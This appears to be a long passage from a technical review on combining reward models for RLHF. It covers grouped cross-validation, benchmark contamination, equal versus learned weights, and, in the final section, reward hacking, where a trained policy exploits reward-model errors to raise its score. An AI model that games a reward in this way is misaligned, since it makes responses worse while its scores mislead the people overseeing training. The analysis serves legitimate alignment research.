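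In PRISM, holding out a person also holds out that person's prompts, because nobody else judged the responses to them. When many annotators judge the same prompts, a clean split must exclude from training every pair that shares a prompt or an annotator with the held-out pairs. If prompts and annotators are each divided into five groups, each fit can use only 64% of the data, and holding out every pair once takes 25 fits per candidate instead of five.

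Statisticians call the grouped version leave-subject-out cross-validation, and Yu and colleagues' optimality theorem covers it. Yu and colleagues apply it to a trial of a respiratory treatment, with 111 patients and four monthly outcomes for each. One patient's outcomes tend to be similar, so they leave out all four together. The sample size n in their theorem is the number of patients, not outcomes. For ranked responses, n would be the number of prompts.

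### How much are linked pairs worth?

Linked pairs carry less information than the same number of independent pairs. Suppose each prompt contributes m pairs, and a model's losses on any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean loss is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent pairs, so n pairs are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 30,000 pairs in groups of 6 with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.5 and the effective sample size is 12,000.

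Ranking more responses to the same prompts soon stops helping. Those 30,000 pairs come from 5,000 prompts, with four responses ranked for each. Ranking nine responses per prompt would produce 180,000 pairs, but they would carry only as much information as about 15,700 independent pairs. The limit for 5,000 prompts, however many responses are ranked, is 5,000 / 0.3, or about 16,700 independent pairs.

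The calculations in earlier sections assumed independent pairs, so they are too favourable for ranked data. For example, choosing among 1,000 configurations with 5,000 held-out pairs could inflate accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage points. If those pairs come in groups of 6 with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they are equivalent to 2,000 independent pairs, and the limit rises to 4.2 points.

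The choice of weights depends on the correlation of the difference between two candidates' losses, which may differ from the correlation of the losses themselves. A developer can avoid estimating it by resampling whole prompts with replacement, refitting the weights each time, and checking how much they vary. Averaging the loss within each prompt first also helps, because otherwise a prompt with nine ranked responses has six times the influence of a prompt with four.

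### Public reward models that may have seen the scoring pairs

A developer who downloads reward models instead of training them cannot retrain them with a fold held out. Weighting these models is still sound if none of them was trained on the preference pairs used to score them, but this can be hard to verify.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) gives a developer's own account of such a case. The company Skywork trained two reward models on 80,000 preference pairs drawn from public datasets, and the larger model came first on RewardBench, a public benchmark of about 3,000 pairs. The RewardBench team then told the company that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. They came from a synthetic dataset that a Llama model had generated, and the RewardBench team suspected that the Llama model had itself trained on those prompts. Skywork removed the matching pairs from that source.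 Its report counts matches with a script that looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words:

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork's 80,000 pairs, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork's 80,000 pairs, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

Cleaning removed more than 90% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only about a third. The remaining matches were spread across other sources. Preference 700K and Nectar, which many other open reward models use, had the same problem.

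The overlap did not visibly inflate the scores. After Skywork retrained its models on the cleaned data, their overall RewardBench scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3. Skywork suggests that many of the removed pairs had preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. The script also compared only prompts, and a model trained on a prompt with different responses learns much less about a scoring pair than one trained on the recorded choice. The case is therefore better evidence that overlap can go unnoticed than that it distorts scores.

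A later outside test is more worrying. Skywork's second series of reward models did much better than earlier ones on seven benchmarks, but the company had not released the training data. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, therefore looked for indirect signs of overfitting. The prompts for 154 JudgeBench questions ask for the answer letter five times in a row, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which should not change which response is correct.

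| Reward model | Original accuracy (%) | After the deletion (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, second series, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second series, 26 million pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, second series | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first series, original data | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first series, cleaned data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

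The flagship model dropped more than twice as much as any other and fell behind the version trained on fewer pairs. With 154 questions, the extra drop is only about a dozen answers. The test also cannot distinguish a model that trained on the benchmark from one that trained on other data with the same template. Wang says the result suggests possible contamination but doesn't prove it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports removing every training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. A stricter search, which covered the responses and used a language model to judge the matches, found no further contamination. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, acknowledges that its own search for shared wording misses paraphrased or translated benchmark questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a broader check that also compares the meaning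 of texts numerically and has a language model judge close matches. Both kinds of search require access to the training data.

Even a little overlap can ruin the weights if it affects one candidate more than the others. In the earlier example, averaging two equally good reward models lowers the loss by 0.005. Suppose one model has memorised 4% of the scoring pairs and its log loss on each of them is 0.5 too low. This lowers its measured average loss by 0.02, which is just enough for it to receive all the weight, so the benefit of averaging disappears.

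The safest scoring pairs are ones that people judged after every candidate was released. If those aren't available, new prompts are better than recycled ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) collects new prompts from people for this reason, whereas most benchmarks reuse prompts from existing evaluations. However, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that questions from a fixed public benchmark may end up in later training data.

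Candidates can be similar even when the scoring pairs are clean. *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. Such models are likely to make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much any weighting can help.

### What refitting costs

With five candidates and five folds, cross-validation takes 25 fold fits and 5 final fits. Each fold fit uses four-fifths of the data, so the total compute is equivalent to 25 full training runs, or five times the compute needed to train each candidate once. In general, K folds with final refits take K times as much compute as training each candidate once. Nested cross-validation multiplies the compute again.

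A developer can skip the final fit for candidates whose weight is exactly zero, which often happens when weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Using fewer folds also saves compute. *SuperHF* (2023) trained one reward model on each half of its data and scored each on the other half, with an average accuracy of 67%. Two half-size runs take no more compute than one full run, but each model learns from only half the pairs.

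Other methods avoid most of the retraining:

| Method | Network training runs for five candidates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation with refits | 30 | The final models are not the ones scored |
| One reserved split | 5 | Fewer pairs for training and for weighting |
| Refitting only the output layer | None, if the other layers are already trained | Leaks if those layers trained on the scoring pairs |
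| Second-order approximation | None beyond one fit per candidate | Suits only small, smooth models |
| Scoring each batch before training on it | 5 | Favours fast learners |

### One reserved split

Ju, Bibaut and van der Laan (2017), in *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, use a single split to weight image classifiers. Once the networks are trained, finding the weights takes one pass over the held-out images and a small convex optimisation. They recommend full cross-validation for small datasets and note that it takes too long when both the data and the library of networks are large.

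For reward models, suppose the developer reserves 500 of the 5,000 prompts in the example above. Those prompts supply 3,000 pairs, which are about as informative as 1,200 independent ones. Estimating four free weights from them adds roughly 4 / (2 × 1,200) = 0.0017 to the expected log loss. The candidates also lose a tenth of their training data. Both effects are small compared with an unavoidable excess loss of 0.02, so for datasets of this size a reserved split is usually a better choice than five times as much training. With only 1,000 pairs in total, the extra training could easily be the better choice.

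### Refitting only the output layer

The output layer of a reward model takes a weighted sum of the language model's features. If the developer freezes the language model and refits only this layer, each fold's fit is a logistic regression, which takes very little compute.

Refitting only the output layer for each fold is legitimate if the frozen layers never trained on the scoring pairs. But suppose the developer first trained the whole network on all the pairs. That training has already pushed the features of recorded winners and losers apart, including those in the held-out fold. An output layer fitted to the other four folds will learn the direction that separates them, and that direction will also separate winners from losers in the fifth. If the network had memorised the data as thoroughly as model M in the earlier example, its supposedly held-out loss could be close to M's training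 loss of 0.010. This is the same mistake as selecting features with all the labels, but it is harder to spot because the developer did refit the last layer.

Even without a leak, the method scores a frozen network with a new output layer, so the weights it produces may not suit networks that the developer plans to deploy with every layer trained.

### Approximating the refits

For models with few parameters, a calculation can replace the refits. Yu and colleagues fit each candidate once, on all the data, and then work out how its parameters would have changed without a given subject. In a logistic regression, let θ̂ be the fitted parameters and uᵢ the contribution of subject i to the gradient of the log-likelihood. Let J₋ᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood without that subject, with the sign reversed. To a first approximation, the parameters without subject i are

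θ₋ᵢ ≈ θ̂ − J₋ᵢ⁻¹ uᵢ.

A subject who strongly influenced the fit has a large uᵢ, so removing that subject changes the parameters a lot. Yu and colleagues add a second-order term because the second derivatives change as the parameters change. The calculation uses only quantities from the one full fit.

In the respiratory study, they compared this approximation with real refits for 64 candidates over 1,000 random splits. The prediction losses were almost identical.

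| Patients used for fitting | Time with approximation | Time with real refits | Mean loss with approximation | Mean loss with real refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1,837 s | 5,996 s | 0.237 | 0.238 |
| 77 | 2,241 s | 15,284 s | 0.196 | 0.196 |

Yu and colleagues also prove that weights from the approximation are asymptotically optimal, but under conditions that large networks do not meet. The number of parameters must be small relative to the number of subjects, and the fitted parameters must exactly solve a smooth set of equations, which they do not if training stopped early. The matrix would also be impractically large. For the 22.5 million parameters that Verhoeven and colleagues trained, it would have about 500 trillion entries and take up roughly two petabytes.

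The approximation is better suited to an output layer on frozen features. With 4,096 features, the matrix has only 17 million entries, which is easy to handle. But 4,096 coefficients is a lot for 5,000 prompts, so the developer would want to check the approximation against a few real refits.

### Scoring each batch before training on it

During the first pass through the data, every batch is new to the model. A training step already computes the reward gaps for the batch before it updates the parameters, so a developer can save those gaps with almost no extra computation. If all the candidates train on the pairs in the same order, the saved gaps form a table like the one from cross-validation, with one row per pair and one column per candidate. Pairs from the same prompt must be in the same batch, as they were when Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model. The method stops working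 in the second epoch because the model has already seen every pair.

The drawback is that most of the saved gaps come from partly trained models. Suppose two candidates start with a log loss of 0.693 and train on 30,000 pairs. The fast learner's loss approaches 0.600, and the slow learner's approaches 0.580. The remaining distance shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1,000 pairs for the fast learner and every 10,000 for the slow one.

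| Loss measured on | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| All 30,000 pairs, each before training on it | 0.603 | 0.616 |
| The last 10,000 pairs, each before training on it | 0.600 | 0.590 |
| New pairs, after training | 0.600 | 0.586 |

Scores from the whole run rank the fast learner higher, although the slow learner ends up better. Using only the last third of the run ranks them correctly but leaves a smaller sample for weighting. The developer still has to choose the starting point, and should do so before looking at the weights.

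Statisticians call the general approach forward validation. It suits time series, where a forecast can use only past data. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Optimal model averaging based on forward-validation*, prove that weights chosen this way asymptotically achieve the lowest possible squared prediction risk. If some candidates are correct, they receive all the weight. The method also lets candidates use different amounts of past data. However, the theorem covers squared error in time series, not log loss with a partly trained network. For reward models, forward validation is therefore a heuristic that needs little compute and has only indirect theoretical support.

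### Deploying the fold fits or the refits

Full cross-validation produces 25 fold fits, which are used to set the weights, and 5 refits, which are trained on all the data. The usual procedure deploys the refits, but the developer could instead average each candidate's five fold fits, an option Valdes and colleagues noted, and apply the weights to those averages.

The main reason to use the fold fits is that the held-out score applies to them directly. Log loss is convex in the reward gap, so averaging the rewards of the five fold fits gives an expected loss no higher than their average expected loss, which is what cross-validation estimates. The loss can be noticeably lower. If the fold fits' gaps on a typical pair have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the predicted probability is about 0.7, averaging five of them reduces the expected log loss by about 0.02. The weights are no longer exactly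 right after averaging, because cross-validation penalised unstable candidates for variation that averaging partly removes, but the guarantee on the loss still holds.

The price is running up to 25 networks instead of 5 on every response that the policy writes during RLHF.

Running refits takes less compute, and they train on 25% more data than each fold fit, so they will often be better as well. But they have no held-out scores, and a large network can behave differently when the data, random seed or number of training steps changes. Reward averaging is also sensitive to scale. If two candidates each have a weight of 0.5 and one refit produces reward gaps 50% larger than its fold fits did, the effective weights become 0.75 and 0.5. The combined prediction is then overconfident and leans towards that candidate, even if the refit ranks every response correctly.

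A developer can check for this without any new judgements by scoring responses to fresh prompts with the refit and the fold fits, then comparing their reward gaps. If the refit's gaps closely match the average of the fold fits' gaps in both order and size, deploying the refit is reasonable. Otherwise, the fold fits are safer. With one reserved split, the problem does not arise as long as the developer deploys the same models used to compute the weights.

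## Do learned weights beat equal weights in experiments with reward models?

Splitting the data and refitting the candidates is worthwhile only if the resulting weights beat giving every reward model the same weight. Equal weights need no scoring pairs, so overlap between training and scoring data cannot distort them. They have also been hard to beat in economic forecasting, where researchers have combined imperfect models for more than fifty years.

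In experiments, equal weights have done well when the reward models were about equally good and badly when one was much better than the others. However, only one of the studies below compares equal weights with a combination of the same scores chosen to minimise prediction error, and none varies the overlap between the data used to train the models and the data used to set the weights.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

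In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson compared ways of combining forecasts of economic growth. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the best weights in their study often adapted little or not at all to the data. Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle.

The usual explanation is estimation error. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), Frazier, Covey and colleagues restate an argument by Smith and Wallis about two forecasts whose best weights are both ½. Estimated weights will miss these values, which raises the mean squared error above that of equal weights by roughly the mean squared difference between the two combined forecasts. If the best weights are unequal, estimating them can help, but the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes work by Elliott showing that the gain is often too small to make up for the estimation error.

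Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, add that analysts often pursue the wrong goal. If one candidate is already about as good as any combination, it makes more sense to try to match that candidate than to find the best combination. With K candidates and n observations, the unavoidable added squared error is of order K log(1 + n/K) / n for finding the best combination and (log K) / n for matching the best candidate. With five candidates and 5,000 observations, the first is about 21 times the second, ignoring constants.

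Qian and colleagues also warn against taking the puzzle as a reason to use equal weights in general. Forecasters usually discard poor models before combining the rest, so the remaining candidates are of similar quality. Researchers also may not draw attention to cases where the simple average did badly. In one of the paper's examples, the first candidate is the correct regression and the second always predicts a constant. The simple average keeps a quarter of the second candidate's excess squared error, however much data there is.

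Earlier simulations fit this account. Equal weights did far worse than learned weights in simulations by Yu and colleagues that included very poor candidates, but matched them in simulations by Mnich and colleagues with only 50 observations.

### How many pairs make learned weights worthwhile?

In the earlier example of two reward models, A and B, averaging them lowered the log loss by 0.005 compared with using either alone, and the loss was roughly a parabola in the weight on A. If the best weight on A is w* instead of ½, equal weights add about 0.02 × (w* − ½)² to the loss. Estimating one free weight from n independent pairs adds about 1/(2n). Learned weights therefore do better on average once n exceeds 25 / (w* − ½)².

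It takes many more pairs to show that they do better. The last column of the table gives the number of test pairs needed for the best weights' advantage over equal weights to reach two standard errors.

| Best weight on A | Loss added by equal weights | Scoring pairs needed to break even | Test pairs needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.00005 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.0002 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
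| 0.75 | 0.00125 | 400 | 6,400 |

If the two models' reward gaps differed by twice as much, equal weights would add four times as much loss, and both numbers of pairs would fall to a quarter of their original values.

Frazier and colleagues found the same difficulty in simulated forecasts. When the best weight on one model was 0.25, a standard test favoured the estimated weights over equal ones less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations. Each sample was split evenly between fitting and testing. The result held for both squared error and log loss. A study that finds no difference between learned and equal weights may therefore have too little test data to detect one.

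Their remedy is to estimate the candidates and the weights in a single step. For reward models, this would mean training all the networks to minimise the loss of their average. The approach suits forecasting models with few parameters, but if the networks can memorise preference pairs, the weights would again depend on in-sample losses that are too optimistic.

Qian and colleagues suggest treating the simple average as another candidate. A developer can do this by comparing equal weights, learned weights and each single model on pairs not used to fit the weights. With five reward models, choosing among these seven options using 5,000 pairs adds loss of order log 7 / 5,000, or about 0.0004. Vassend's criterion, which did well in small samples, slightly favours equal weights by design.

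### Two reward models of similar quality

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined two reward models that judge answers about images as well as text. They trained both models on the same seven preference datasets but started from different pretrained models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. One method weighted each model by its accuracy on 1,000 validation pairs. Another weighted each by its "confidence", the average reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. A third weighted them equally.

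| Accuracy (%) | VL-Reward Bench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench | Multimodal RewardBench | Mean of two text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model alone | 79.9 | 90.6 | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| InternVL model alone | 79.9 | 87.8 | 66.7 | 81.1 |
| Weights from accuracy | 81.4 | 91.2 | 71.0 | 77.6 |
| Weights from confidence | 81.4 | 88.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Equal weights | 83.4 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 80.7 |

Equal weights beat both sets of validation-based weights in every column, but some of the differences are tiny. Judging by the published scores, MM-RLHF-Reward Bench has 170 pairs, so the gap between 92.9% and 91.2% is three pairs.

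The gap on the text benchmarks is harder to explain. Weights proportional to accuracy are nearly equal unless the accuracies are very different. Even if one model had been right on 90% of the validation pairs and the other on 75%, the weights would have been about 0.55 and 0.45. Yet text accuracy fell by 3.1 points, about half the difference in accuracy between the equal average and the Qwen model alone. Another difference between the methods, such as how they scaled the rewards, probably contributed.

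Both validation-based methods score the models separately rather than minimising the loss of the average, so their weights don't account for whether the models make different mistakes. Confidence is an especially poor basis for weights. If one model's reward gaps are twice as large as the other's, it receives twice the weight and has four times the influence on a plain reward average, whether or not the confidence is justified. Memorising training pairs also enlarges the gaps on those pairs.

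We cannot tell from the study whether any overlap between the training and validation data made the weights worse. The 1,000 validation pairs came from the training datasets, and the description of the comparison does not mention withholding them from training. If the models did train on these pairs, the weights were fitted in-sample. But both models trained on the same data, so their measured performance may have been inflated by similar amounts, and reusing the pairs would then have changed the weights little.

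Adding a different kind of model helped more than changing the weights. A third reward model, built from a text-only language model and trained only on the text data, raised accuracy on the text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%.

### Ten judges with different criteria

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success for learned combinations. Its ten candidates were language models instructed to score responses on different criteria, such as truthfulness, clarity or conciseness. The target was a score from one of 14 people simulated by another language model. The combination was fitted on 80% of 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested on the other 20%.

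The results are values of R², the share of the variation in the target scores that a prediction explains:

| Prediction | R² on test data |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of the ten judges, on a fixed scale | 0.498 |
| Linear regression on a single summary score | 0.544 |
| Separate fitted curve for each judge | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

The regression in the third row appears to use the mean of the judges, so it keeps equal weights and fits only a scale and an intercept. If so, more than half of the neural network's gain over the plain mean comes from better scaling, and the remaining 0.034 comes from treating the judges differently and allowing nonlinear relationships. The equivalent of this regression for reward averaging is equal weights with a fitted temperature. It needs only one parameter and is a fairer baseline than an unscaled average.

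The judges were not trained on the simulated people's scores, so the fitted combination could not favour judges for memorising those scores. However, Sprejer and colleagues searched over settings for the learned combinations and do not say which examples they used to score the settings. If they used the 400 test examples, the search inflated the results somewhat. The scores are also simulated people's ratings of single responses, so they are only indirect evidence about how humans choose between two responses.

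Sprejer and colleagues distorted the scores to imitate judges who were too harsh, too generous or reluctant to give extreme scores. The R² of the equally weighted mean fell by up to 40%, while the learned combinations were much more stable.

### One strong reward model and two weaker ones

*CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how equal weights perform when the candidates differ greatly in quality. The paper tests three frozen public reward models on human votes from LM-Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers. It also tests them on the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which was kept out of training.

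| Accuracy (%) | LM-Arena | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 alone | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| ArmoRM alone | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| OffsetBias alone | 48.6 | 55.8 |
| Equal average of the three | 56.5 | 58.9 |
| Skywork with a new output network | 66.8 | 61.2 |
| Fusion of all three | 68.0 | 61.7 |

The equal average was 3.9 percentage points less accurate than Skywork alone on LM-Arena. Learned weights could have avoided this loss by putting all the weight on Skywork, but the study did not test a weighted average of the scores.

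Instead, the fusion method trains a new network on the models' hidden states, the internal numbers from which they compute their rewards. It beat the equal average by 11.5 points on LM-Arena. A similar network trained on Skywork's hidden states alone came within 1.2 points of the fusion method there and within 0.5 points on PPE, so adapting one good model to the target data mattered more than adding the other two.

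The researchers compared progressively larger sets of reward models, and their main method uses the set that scored best on the same LM-Arena and PPE data reported in the table. This slightly favours the fusion method. It is also unclear whether the frozen models had already been trained on some of the LM-Arena votes.

### Choosing a reward model for each pair

A single set of weights applies to every prompt, even if one reward model is better at mathematics and another at safety. Routing selects one reward model for each pair, which is equivalent to giving that model a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.

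In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2026) trained a router for four reward models on 50,402 preference pairs. The router learned to predict, from the prompt and both responses, which of the four models agreed with the human choice. They tested it on new pairs from HelpSteer3, one of the two training datasets, and on RewardBench 2. Both test sets included only pairs that at least one of the four models judged correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%.

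| Accuracy (%) | HelpSteer3 (1,723 pairs) | RewardBench 2 (2,939 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| Majority vote | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Router | 90.3 | 87.9 |

The router beat the majority vote by seven points on data from its training distribution. On RewardBench 2, it beat the best single model by 0.27 points, or about eight pairs. Most of what it learned about which model to use did not carry over to the new distribution.

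The majority vote is the closest baseline to equal weights, but it ignores the size of the reward gaps, so it is not a substitute for a reward average. Wu and Lu also picked the four models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, so the second test set influenced the choice of candidates. They do not say whether any candidates had trained on the router's training pairs. If some had, the router would have overestimated them. The large gain on new HelpSteer3 pairs suggests that any such overlap did not ruin the router, provided the candidates had not trained on those test pairs too.

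The full method keeps updating the router while it trains a policy. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy beat its starting point 63.2% of the time, compared with 61.9% when using the best single reward model and 60.8% when using a majority vote. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

### Weighting reference models instead of reward models

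A related experiment uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO discourages the policy from moving far from a fixed language model, called the reference. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) tested whether a weighted set of seven references would work better than one. From each of two datasets, they used 5,000 pairs for training, 1,000 for setting the weights and 1,000 for testing.

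On the safety dataset SafeRLHF, six of the seven references, each used alone in training, gave higher test accuracy than every weighted combination. On UltraFeedback, weights proportional to held-out accuracy gave the highest mean test accuracy, but the margin was within the error bars. Weights proportional to held-out confidence did poorly on both datasets because they put most of the weight on Phi-3-Medium, which was the most overconfident reference and was often wrong. This supports the argument against weighting by confidence when averaging rewards.

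The study has no equal-weights baseline, so it cannot show whether learning the weights helped. It also looks more relevant to data reuse than it is. Wu and Echarghaoui criticise an older method for setting each pair's weights with the same labelled pair that trains the policy. But the older weights are proportional to

|log π(preferred response) − log π(rejected response)|,

where π is the probability that a reference gives to a response. Swapping the two labels leaves the absolute value unchanged. The weights therefore depend on the pair but not on the recorded choice, and the poor results of the older method are not evidence of harm from reusing labels.

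### Weights set on the test benchmark

In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) weighted reward models using test data. They used nine reward models to choose training examples for image inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture. They weighted each reward model by the score GPT-4 had given to an inpainting model trained with it, then had GPT-4 judge the weighted and equal combinations on the same benchmark.

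With the inpainting model FLUX.1 Fill, the weighted combination scored 89.2 out of 100 and the equally weighted one scored 87.6. But the GPT-4 scores used to set the weights ranged only from 83.9 to 84.7, so the largest weight was about 1% above the smallest. Such small differences can change little except the order of nearly tied images, and the gain more likely came from variation between training runs. Dropping one weak reward model and weighting the rest equally gave almost the same score, 89.0.

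### Which studies could reveal the effect of shared data?

| Study | Had the candidates trained on the weighting data? | What did the test data influence? | Equal-weights baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BaseReward* | Possibly | Choice of training datasets and model design | Yes |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Not on its labels | Possibly the settings of the combination | Yes |
| *CSPF* | Unknown | Choice of reward models to fuse | Yes |
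| Wu and Lu | Unknown | Choice of candidates | Majority vote only |
| Wu and Echarghaoui | Unknown | Nothing reported | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Not on its GPT-4 scores | The weights | Yes |

Of the six studies, Sprejer and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that learned combinations can beat equal weights when the candidates have not trained on the labels. None of the studies can measure the effect of training the candidates and fitting the weights on the same data, because none fits weights for the same candidates both on pairs they trained on and on new pairs.

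An experiment to isolate that effect could start with 60,000 preference pairs, split by prompt. The researchers would reserve 20,000 for testing and 10,000 for weighting. They would train five reward models on the other 30,000, once on all of them and once for each of five folds, and compute three sets of weights:

- In-sample weights, from the full fits' reward gaps on 10,000 of their own training pairs.
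- Out-of-fold weights, from the fold fits' reward gaps on the same 10,000 pairs.
- Clean weights, from the full fits' reward gaps on the 10,000 reserved pairs.

They would then apply each set of weights, and equal weights, to the same full fits and compare the log loss on the test pairs. If the in-sample weights did worse than the clean ones, the difference would be the increase in loss from reusing the data. Any such difference for the out-of-fold weights would be the increase from scoring the fold fits instead of the models in the final average. Repeating the experiment with different splits would distinguish both increases from chance.

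If all five models trained for one epoch and had similar optimism, the three sets of weights might barely differ. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with one model trained for three epochs, which should receive too much weight when the weights are fitted in-sample. They could also replace 1%, 5% or 25% of the reserved pairs with training pairs to see how much overlap distorts the weights.

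With 20,000 independent test pairs, the experiment could detect a serious distortion. In the two-model example, a weight that is off by 0.25 adds 0.00125 to the loss, about 3.5 standard errors. The effect of tuning would be harder to detect. In the earlier calculation, choosing one model from 1,000 configurations on 5,000 scoring pairs added at most about 0.0003, which is less than two standard errors.

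## Does a low held-out loss still matter once a policy is trained against the average?

Cross-validation estimates how well the average predicts choices between responses like those in the preference data. Those responses usually come from the policy before reinforcement learning or from other language models. Training then makes high-reward responses more common, including those the average scores too highly. The held-out pairs may contain very few of these overrated responses, so even with a perfectly clean split, a low held-out loss doesn't guarantee that the average is accurate on the responses the trained policy writes.

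Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, happens when a policy earns more reward by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of writing better responses. A low held-out loss still matters while the policy stays close to the responses in the data, but becomes less informative as the policy moves away from them.

### A reward that is wrong about one rare response

The usual safeguard, as Liu and colleagues explain, is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training maximises the expected reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The policy that does best on this objective gives each response y a probability proportional to

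π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ),

where π₀(y) is the starting probability and r(y) is the reward. A small λ allows large changes.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. The reward is 0.6 times the chance that a response is acceptable plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature.

| Response | Starting probability | Chance of being acceptable | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
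|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C is the worst response but has the highest reward. Data from the starting policy hardly shows this, because when two responses drawn from that policy differ, they are usually A and B. The reward therefore ranks 92.5% of differing pairs correctly.

As λ approaches zero, the policy always writes C, and the share of acceptable responses falls from 74.3% to 40%. Gans reports these two endpoints. The values in between, which follow from the formula, show that training helps at first.

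| λ | Probability of C | Expected reward | Acceptable responses | The policy's own pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 0.552 | 74.3% | 92.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.594 | 82.4% | 79.9% |
| 0.035 | 6.6% | 0.619 | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| 0.01 | 23.2% | 0.625 | 78.4% | Almost none |
| 0.005 | 69.0% | 0.634 | 55.5% | Almost none |

Once λ is below about 0.0083, the policy is worse than it was before training. Expected reward rises throughout, and accuracy on the original held-out pairs stays at 92.5% because those pairs don't change, so neither measure shows the decline. Accuracy on pairs from the current policy falls early, even while the policy is still improving. By λ = 0.035, training has almost eliminated B, so most of the remaining comparisons are between A and C, which the reward ranks in the wrong order.

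This can happen even without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n = 50, the developer in this example would keep C 64% of the time.

### How far a held-out score carries over

A low held-out loss limits the damage if the policy has not moved far. The expected excess loss on any pair is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it cannot be negative. Therefore, if training makes no pair more than W times as common as it was in the data, the excess loss on the policy's pairs is at most W times the excess loss on the collected pairs.

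Suppose the average has an excess loss of 0.02 on the collected pairs. Its excess loss on the policy's pairs is then at most 0.1 if W = 5, and at most 0.7 if W = 35. The second limit is useless because always predicting 0.5 has an excess loss of at most 0.693. Halving the original excess loss would double the largest W the developer can tolerate.

But W can grow very quickly. A pair contains two responses, so if each becomes six times as likely, the pair becomes 36 times as likely. Language models also build responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If training raises the probability of each token in a 100-token response by 5%, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such responses about 17,000 times as likely.

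### Five reward models with different random seeds

If different reward models overrate different responses, averaging them should make reward hacking harder. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this in 2023. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, so they could measure the "true" reward throughout training. They used it to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

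They then trained five much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. All five had the same data and settings but different random seeds, which changed the initial output layer and the order of the training data. The researchers combined the five rewards in three ways: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to their variance.

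In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three combinations beat the average result of using one reward model, improving true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, the true reward from using the mean eventually fell as n grew. Taking the lowest reward or penalising variance avoided this overoptimisation.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the lowest reward or the variance penalty reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

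These experiments used equal weights, and cross-validation would probably have given similar ones, since models that differ only in their seed tend to have similar held-out losses. The models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Different pretraining seeds

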